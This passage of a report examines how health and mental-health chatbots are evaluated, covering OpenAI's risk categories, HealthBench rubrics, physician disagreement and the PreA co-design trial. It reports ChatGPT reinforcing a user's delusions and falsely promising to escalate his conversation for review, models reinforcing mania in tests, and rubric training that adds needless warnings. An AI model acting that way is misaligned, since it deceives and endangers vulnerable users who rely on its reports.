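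*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tests chatbots in high-risk conversations. Its six clinicians agreed 98% of the time on the chatbot's clinical judgement, but only 66% of the time on how severe a person's suicide risk was. A company that has to separate passing suicidal thoughts from real intent must therefore make the kind of judgement on which clinicians agree least.

### What OpenAI uses the categories for

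OpenAI uses the guides to train ChatGPT, test new versions and estimate how many users are in trouble. In October 2025, it estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. Some people fell into more than one group. With more than 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is about 1.2 million people.

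Small detection errors can badly distort such figures because the conditions are rare. Suppose that 70 of every 100,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 63 people correctly and about 100 by mistake. Counting the flags would give a rate of 0.16%, more than twice the true one. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms and that its estimates may change a lot as it revises the guides. Like the forum studies, it counts what people write, because it has no diagnoses to compare with.

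The test results have a similar limitation. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the share of acceptable responses rose from 27% in August 2025 to 93% in October in the mental health test, and from 51% to 98% in the emotional reliance test. Language models graded the responses on whether they followed OpenAI's policies. The August model had probably never been trained on the new guides, so some of the increase may only show that the October model had learned the company's rules. The clinicians' ratings are better evidence of a real improvement. Clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses than they did with GPT-4o, an older model.

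The choice of category can also determine who reads a conversation. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, which predates the three guides, the company sent conversations about plans to hurt other people to human reviewers, who could refer an imminent threat to the police. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy.

### Changes since October 2025

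The original guides mostly concerned danger to the user. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that by May 2026 the company had also trained ChatGPT to recognise signs of harm to others that build up over time. ChatGPT can now use "safety summaries", short notes about worrying things a user said in earlier conversations. Clinicians advised on when to create a summary and how long the model should use it. This is closer to the DepressionSymp practitioners' description of risk as something that develops gradually.

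The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance in OpenAI's tests but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate summary could do more damage than one bad response, because it can affect how ChatGPT responds to the person in later conversations.

OpenAI has also widened its tests. Its *GPT-5.6 August Updates* includes simulated users and separate tests for under-18s. In September 2026, *Introducing MentalHealthBench* presented a public test, developed with more than 80 licensed experts, that covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as crises. The company conceded that most earlier tests had concentrated on emergencies and used broad criteria set in advance.

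### Criticism from clinicians and users

Vowels and colleagues, most of them psychologists, argue that recognising one clearly stated crisis is not enough. Risks can overlap, as when a person who mentions a violent partner is also suicidal, and people often reveal them indirectly. In their tests, 125 chatbot versions averaged 99.8 out of 100 for clinical judgement but 79.9 for exploring the risk, which includes asking the person about it. A guide that only sorts responses into good and bad could easily miss this weakness. OpenAI's May update partly addresses the criticism by covering risks that emerge slowly, but the company reported whether responses were safe, not whether ChatGPT asked the right questions.

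Transluce, an independent AI research organisation, defined 14 behaviours with more than 30 clinical experts and tested 77 chatbot versions from several companies on simulated users in crisis. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for older ones such as GPT-4o. The improvement therefore also appears in tests the companies didn't run. But recent models would still help with creative writing about suicide even when details suggested the story was about the user. Someone has to decide whether such a request counts as fiction or a warning sign, and a blanket ban would also stop people from writing honestly about grief or recovery.

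People who have been through a crisis have mostly been heard afterwards, through journalists and lawyers. For nearly a month in May 2025, ChatGPT encouraged Allan Brooks to believe that the world's fate was in his hands. Brooks later gave his transcripts, more than a million words, to Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. When Brooks tried to report the problem, ChatGPT falsely promised to pass the conversation on for review. Brooks needed someone to act on the problem, not a better definition of delusion, because OpenAI already had tools that could detect it.

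NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) tells the story of Sophie Rottenberg, 29, through her mother, Laura Reiley. Before her death, Rottenberg confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Her case raises the question of whether anyone else should be told, which a risk category can't settle. Telling a relative might save a life, but it might also stop people from confiding in anything. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a compromise that lets adults choose a trusted contact in advance, who may get a notification if the user seems to need support. People with experience of suicidal thoughts would be good judges of whether they would have used this feature. OpenAI says it worked on it with its clinicians and its Council on Well-Being and AI, but does not mention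 people with that experience.

### Who could overrule whom

| Project | Who wrote the categories | Who settled disagreements | Part played by people with mental illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical forum study | Researchers, using the platform's own topics | A matching rule | Wrote the posts |
| DepressionSymp | The researchers, then the practitioners | The lead researcher | Wrote the posts |
| K-Bench | The research team | The most common rating, then two researchers | Their experiences informed the test cases |
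| ChatGPT | OpenAI, with clinicians' review | OpenAI | Their conversations supplied data |

DepressionSymp's practitioners influenced the categories, since the researchers adopted their whole list. But the practitioners had no vote, and the lead researcher decided how each of the 30 posts fitted the new categories. OpenAI consulted over ten times as many clinicians but doesn't describe giving them a vote or veto either, so the number of experts consulted is a poor guide to their power.

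Clinicians had a stronger say in a project at Johns Hopkins University to test AI for psychiatric intake, the first interview with a new patient. *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that five of the ten team members were behavioural-health professionals or trainees, and that the team either piloted its design decisions or voted on them. If everyone voted, neither half could outvote the other. The team also judged interviews on more than the number of facts collected, which changed the result. The AI recovered 88% of the listed facts about simulated patients, against 39% for six clinicians, but after identifying a safety concern, it explored it adequately only half as often as they did. The team mentions no patients among its members.

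A court may overrule a company and order changes, but only after someone has come to harm. By February 2026, a California court had combined several mental-health lawsuits over ChatGPT into one proceeding, and OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgement until the facts emerged. Spring Health (2026), an American mental health company, asked for public comments on its draft criteria for how chatbots should respond to people at risk of harm from others. Anyone can object to the draft, including people who have faced that risk, but the company still decides what to do with the comments.

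One practitioner in the second DepressionSymp study suggested letting clients read the summary of their symptoms and correct it before anyone acts on it. A client would not need to know the DSM-5 to explain that they stopped going to the gym because it closed.

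## Health chatbots: who decides what a good answer is

A health question put to a chatbot rarely has one correct label. Someone who asks about a blood result may need an explanation, a follow-up question or advice to go to hospital, and two good answers may be quite different. Developers therefore score the whole answer against a rubric, a list of criteria such as "tells the user to seek emergency care". Each criterion is a category with two labels, met and not met, so the people who write the rubric define a good answer. Developers use rubrics to test models and sometimes to train them. The definition affects many people. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week.

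### How HealthBench works

In 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a public test of 5,000 health conversations. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that the company built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. OpenAI chose difficult conversations, some of them synthetic and others from people who were trying to make a model fail. Each ends with a message from a patient or clinician that the model has to answer.

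Physicians wrote a separate list of criteria for each conversation, with 48,562 in total and a median of 11 per conversation. They also weighted each criterion, assigning up to 10 points for something desirable and a penalty for something harmful. In its accounts of this work, OpenAI credits physicians with defining a good answer and does not mention patients or nurses.

Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, reads each answer and decides which criteria it meets. The score is

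score = points for all criteria met, minus penalties / total of the positive points available

OpenAI also released two smaller versions. HealthBench Hard has 1,000 especially difficult conversations, and HealthBench Consensus uses only criteria that at least two physicians validated.

### One scored answer

In an invented example, a user writes that their father, who takes ibuprofen for his knee, has felt dizzy since yesterday and has black stools. The user asks what to give him for his stomach. Black stools can be a sign of bleeding in the gut, which ibuprofen can cause.

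| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to get emergency care now | +10 | Met | Not met |
| Says to stop the ibuprofen | +7 | Not met | Met |
| Asks whether he takes blood thinners | +5 | Not met | Met |
| Uses plain language | +3 | Met | Met |
| Suggests treating him at home and waiting | −8 | Not met | Not met |
| Score | | 13/25 = 0.52 | 15/25 = 0.60 |

Answer B scores higher, although only answer A includes the advice to get the father to hospital. That advice earns more points than any other single criterion, but three lesser criteria together earn more. A physician could prevent this by giving the other criteria fewer points, or the developer could make emergency advice required.

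The result also depends on how the grader reads the criteria. If answer B advises the user to "see a doctor soon", a lenient grader might count that as advising emergency care, which would raise the score from 0.60 to 1. *ExecRubrics* (2026) criticises criteria such as "appropriately recommends urgent care" because someone still has to judge what "appropriately" means.

### Why physicians disagree about the criteria

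GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. This makes the model a reasonable substitute for a second physician, but matching that level of agreement is a low standard if physicians often disagree. A single grader also applies the same habits to all 5,000 conversations, whereas a panel of physicians brings a mixture.

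*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examined why physicians disagree about whether a chatbot's answer meets a criterion. Only 2.4% of the variation in their labels came from differences between individual physicians, so strict and lenient graders are not the main problem. Another 15.8% came from differences between criteria, some of which are easier to meet than others. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case, and neither medical specialty nor the wording of the criteria explained much of it.

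Missing context and ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55. If physicians disagreed on 20% of clear cases, for example, they would disagree on about 39% of unclear ones. Real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect, presumably because physicians can agree that an answer should admit uncertainty even when they can't agree on the diagnosis. Test designers could therefore reduce disagreement by supplying the missing facts, but only slightly, because missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the total variation.

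### Newer tests and scores

OpenAI followed HealthBench with HealthBench Professional in April 2026. *MDIA* (2026) describes how the company reduced 15,079 conversations written by physicians to 525 tasks, such as advising on a patient's care or drafting a document. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's) gives the first results. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 out of 100 in OpenAI's product for clinicians and 48.1 outside it. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8. Physicians who wrote their own answers, with unlimited time and internet access, scored 43.7.

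Physicians may have done so badly on criteria that physicians wrote because complete answers score higher on a checklist, and practising clinicians tend to be brief. In *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, experts' reference answers averaged 94 words, while models typically write 200 to 500. This is probably not the whole explanation, because in a separate comparison by OpenAI, a panel of physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above those written by other physicians.

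OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports these scores for its models:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |

The scores include a correction for length, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. On HealthBench Professional, an answer loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so the correction lowered its score of 68.2 by about 3.5 points. The correction is sensible, but OpenAI also had to choose the 2,000-character threshold.

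OpenAI believes the original HealthBench is close to its "noise ceiling", the point at which better answers no longer produce reliably better scores. Its own figures fit this, since it reported a score of 59.8 for its o3 model in 2025, while GPT-6 Astra scored 56.9 before the length correction. The comparison is rough because o3 may have written longer answers, but GPT-6 Astra is a far more capable model. A score near 60 therefore doesn't mean 40% of a model's medical advice is wrong.

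Small technical choices also affect the results. In 115 of the 525 Professional tasks, the user sends a second message that refines the question. *MDIA* found that OpenAI's reference code passes only the last message to the model, although the criteria assume the model has seen the earlier ones. OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's health scores 19 days after publishing them because it had set up the test wrongly. *MDIA* also warns of a conflict of interest when a company that sells models supplies the test. OpenAI has released HealthBench's data and scoring methods, so outsiders can find such errors, but OpenAI chose the physicians and the tasks.

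### Do the criteria match medical evidence?

*GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench gives no clear reason for including particular criteria or weighting some above others, and doesn't tie them to medical evidence. *GAPS* proposes generating criteria automatically from clinical guidelines.

A later paper, *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026), answers part of the objection. It compared the criteria in HealthBench Professional with published guidelines, using a language model and manual checks. Of 985 clinical criteria, 881 had support in a guideline, 67 had none and 28 contradicted one. The other nine covered points on which evidence or consensus was lacking, according to the guideline. Allowing for errors, the paper estimates that at least 86% of the criteria were supported. The physicians' criteria were evidently not arbitrary, but guidelines rarely specify how many points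 each recommendation is worth. Agreement with a guideline also does not show that a patient who followed the chatbot's advice got better.

Guidelines also differ between countries, and other teams have written or adapted criteria for their own patients. Seven physicians annotated and reviewed material for *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench. *ClinConsensus* (2026) covers 2,500 cases from Chinese practice and requires an answer to reach a threshold, which limits how far meeting some criteria can make up for missing others. WHBench included fertility nurses on its expert panel and also scores whether an answer avoids bias and considers the patient's social circumstances. If no criterion covers a patient's inability to pay for treatment, an answer can leave it out without losing points.

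### When criteria become training data

Developers can also train a model to meet the criteria. *Cura 1T* (2026) started from Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model that scored 0.503 on HealthBench Professional. It lost points mostly by leaving out things the physicians wanted, so the developers trained it on examples that corrected these omissions.

The first attempt raised the overall score to 0.601, but the answers that got worse lost an average of about 0.25. The developers abandoned that version. They then removed boilerplate copied from medical chart templates, added cleaner examples and shortened the training. The final model scored 0.662. The first attempt shows that the average score can rise while some users get worse answers, as happened with the chest X-ray models.

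Criteria also have more influence when they are used in training. A badly chosen criterion makes a test score misleading, but training on it can teach the model to add an unnecessary warning to millions of answers. OpenAI says physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses, and that it turns their feedback into criteria for measuring and improving ChatGPT.

Writing criteria at this scale is expensive, so developers have an incentive to let language models do it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of such tests, cites a finding that replacing model-written criteria with human-written ones made automated graders about 27% more accurate. That is a good reason to have people write the criteria, though it doesn't establish that all of them should be physicians.

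### Eight physicians and four values

Even physicians who agree on the medical facts can want different advice. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, built a test from 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable recommendations. They tagged how each recommendation affected four values common in medical ethics:

- autonomy, or respecting the patient's wishes
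- beneficence, or acting in the patient's interest
- nonmaleficence, or avoiding harm
- justice, or balancing individual and public goods fairly

For each value, the tag was "promotes", "violates" or "neutral". In one case, a psychiatrist has to decide whether to hold a patient in hospital against their will. Holding the patient is tagged as promoting beneficence and nonmaleficence but violating autonomy and justice.

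A language model drafted the cases, and physicians rejected 60 of the 110 they reviewed. Eight other physicians tagged the remaining 50 again to check the tags, with two or three working independently on each case. On average, two physicians gave the same tag 59.0% of the time. In 83% of the disagreements, one physician thought the value was engaged and the other chose "neutral", so they gave opposite tags in only about 7% of comparisons. In the psychiatric case, for example, a physician could easily think that justice is irrelevant to the decision and choose "neutral".

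A physician who doesn't notice that a value is at stake won't write a criterion for it, and adjusting the weights of the other criteria afterwards cannot correct the omission. A second reader might notice what is missing, especially a patient who has been in that situation.

Chandak and colleagues also asked 25 physicians to choose a recommendation in each of the 50 cases. In 24 of them, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. When the researchers asked each of 12 language models the same question ten times, the typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times in 82% of cases. Patients who ask the same chatbot about such a dilemma will therefore mostly hear the same advice, even where doctors would disagree.

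Most of the models' priorities fell within the range found among the individual physicians. The test forced a choice, but in normal use a chatbot can explain both options and ask what matters to the patient. A criterion could reward it for doing so. The panel consisted of US physicians, so the study can't show whether patients would have set the same priorities.

### Two graduates in place of patients

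In *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries*, Randhawa, Raza and colleagues (2026) hired two lay annotators rather than clinicians to label whether a patient's question calls for empathy, so that a model could recognise this before it replies. They wanted "to capture the patient's perspective", because earlier research had found that clinicians miss 70% to 90% of opportunities to show empathy, and that patients and clinicians often rate the same clinician's empathy differently.

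Both annotators were from Pakistan and had strong English. One was a man with a degree in computer science, and the other was a woman with a master's in linguistics. Each received $360 for about a month's work. They labelled 1,296 questions from two public collections of online medical consultations. For each question, they decided whether a doctor should respond with warmth or concern, and whether the doctor should show understanding of the patient's feelings or situation.

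The two annotators agreed on the first decision for 76% of the questions (kappa 0.52) and on the second for 69% (kappa 0.40). They had already trained on 200 other questions in three rounds, meeting after each round to align their labels. The training probably made the labels more consistent, but it also moved both annotators towards the researchers' definition of when empathy is appropriate.

Using lay annotators makes sense because the person who receives a reply is the best judge of whether it feels kind. But neither annotator had sent these questions. Both were educated English speakers without medical training, and two people may not represent even that group well. A frightened parent, someone with a long illness or a person who writes little English might want a different kind of reply. Randhawa and colleagues recommend more culturally diverse annotators and input from clinicians. A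 service that collects new questions could also ask the senders what kind of reply they want.

GPT-4o agreed with the annotators more closely than they agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.61 and 0.66. But the researchers calculated those figures only on questions where the two annotators had already agreed. This leaves out the hardest questions, so the result does not show that GPT-4o understands patients better than a person does.

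### A chatbot designed with patients and health workers

Patients had a larger role in PreA, a Chinese chatbot that interviews people before they see a hospital specialist. Many patients in China go to a hospital without a referral, so the specialist starts with almost no information. PreA asks about the patient's symptoms and history, then writes a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests.

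The developers had planned to train their chatbot on recorded conversations between local doctors and patients. In the essay *Why building AI for healthcare requires stakeholders, not just a dataset*, they recall a community health worker's warning that "you will just teach it our old problems". Doctors in busy clinics take shortcuts, and a model trained on their conversations will learn them. The developers instead kept a standard OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, and shaped its behaviour through instructions and supporting software.

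*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how 120 patients and caregivers, 36 community health workers, 38 nurses and 15 physicians in 11 provinces tried to find faults in a chatbot called PreA. The design process produced five measures of a good consultation: efficiency, recognising the patient's needs, clarity, completeness and friendliness. Feedback from these groups also led to a target of eight to ten exchanges per conversation and influenced the choice of outcomes for the trial. Patients helped decide what to measure, but the panel that scored PreA on the five measures consisted of four doctors and a graduate student trained in AI ethics.

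### What the trial found

The trial took place at two large hospitals in western China between February and April 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 2,138 people to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or not use it, and analysed data from 2,069 of them. The patients saw 111 specialists in 24 fields. The table compares people who used PreA alone with those who did not use it.

| Main outcome | PreA alone | No PreA |
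|---|---|---|
| Length of consultation | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes |
| Specialist's rating of how far the report helped care (1–5) | 3.69 | 1.73 |
| Patient's rating of ease of communication (1–5) | 3.99 | 3.44 |

All three differences were statistically significant, and staff help had no significant effect. The consultations were 28.7% shorter, which is the strongest result because it came from electronic records. But specialists spent 15 seconds reading each PreA report, compared with 4 seconds for the usual one. With that time included, the reduction was about 24%. Patients spent another three and a half minutes with the chatbot, so their total time went up.

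The ratings are weaker evidence. Basu (2026) points out in *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions* that patients knew whether they had used PreA, and that specialists could easily tell. The report for the comparison group gave only the patient's age and sex, so almost any proper report would have seemed more helpful. The trial did not measure whether patients got the right diagnosis or came to harm, and Basu adds that a shorter consultation isn't necessarily better when consultations already last only four minutes.

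### Whether participation made the difference

The trial does not isolate the effect of participation, because its only comparison was between no chatbot and one that patients and health workers had helped design. A version written by engineers alone might have shortened consultations just as much.

The claim for participation is based on an earlier simulation in which Tao and colleagues had two versions of PreA interview 300 virtual patients. Experts who did not know which version they were judging scored the resulting reports from 1 to 5.

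| | PreA | PreA after training on recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a history | 4.56 | 3.86 |
| Diagnosis | 4.67 | 2.47 |
| Choice of tests | 4.23 | 2.21 |

The researchers trained the second version on 515 recorded consultations from the same 11 provinces. It gave no diagnosis in 30% of cases and failed to suggest tests the patient needed in 39%.

According to the paper, the second version was the co-designed chatbot with extra training, although the developers' essay presents this as a comparison between a model designed with communities and a model trained on data. Both versions were co-designed, so the comparison shows only that the extra training did harm. Tao and colleagues explain that this training overrode the co-designed instructions whenever the two conflicted. The developers had also refined PreA on virtual patients from the same set of 600, which may have given it an advantage.

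The simulation still supports the health worker's warning. Recorded consultations are a poor model of good care if the doctors in them had too little time, and the second version also copied their unfriendly tone. Basu reads the result as an argument against training on raw local conversations, not against every use of local data. A team could, for instance, train on consultations that patients and doctors had chosen as good. Experts may also have marked down some answers that made sense locally, such as those that didn't suggest a test because a rural clinic couldn't provide it.

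*A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a companion trial, tested a different chatbot on 2,113 people, half of whom first watched short lessons on how to use it. The lessons raised a score for participants' awareness of their health needs from 2.34 to 2.95 out of 5. Patients, caregivers and health workers had helped design the lessons and voted on priorities. But both groups used the same co-designed chatbot, so this trial doesn't show whether co-design improves a chatbot either.

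To measure the effect of participation, researchers would need to compare PreA with a chatbot built on the same model and given as much revision time, but without input from patients or community health workers. They would randomly assign patients to one of the two and check diagnoses as well as visit length. PreA's developers shaped it mainly through instructions, so a second version should be fairly easy to build. Recruitment should also be feasible, since the two hospitals recruited more than 2,000 people in under three months.
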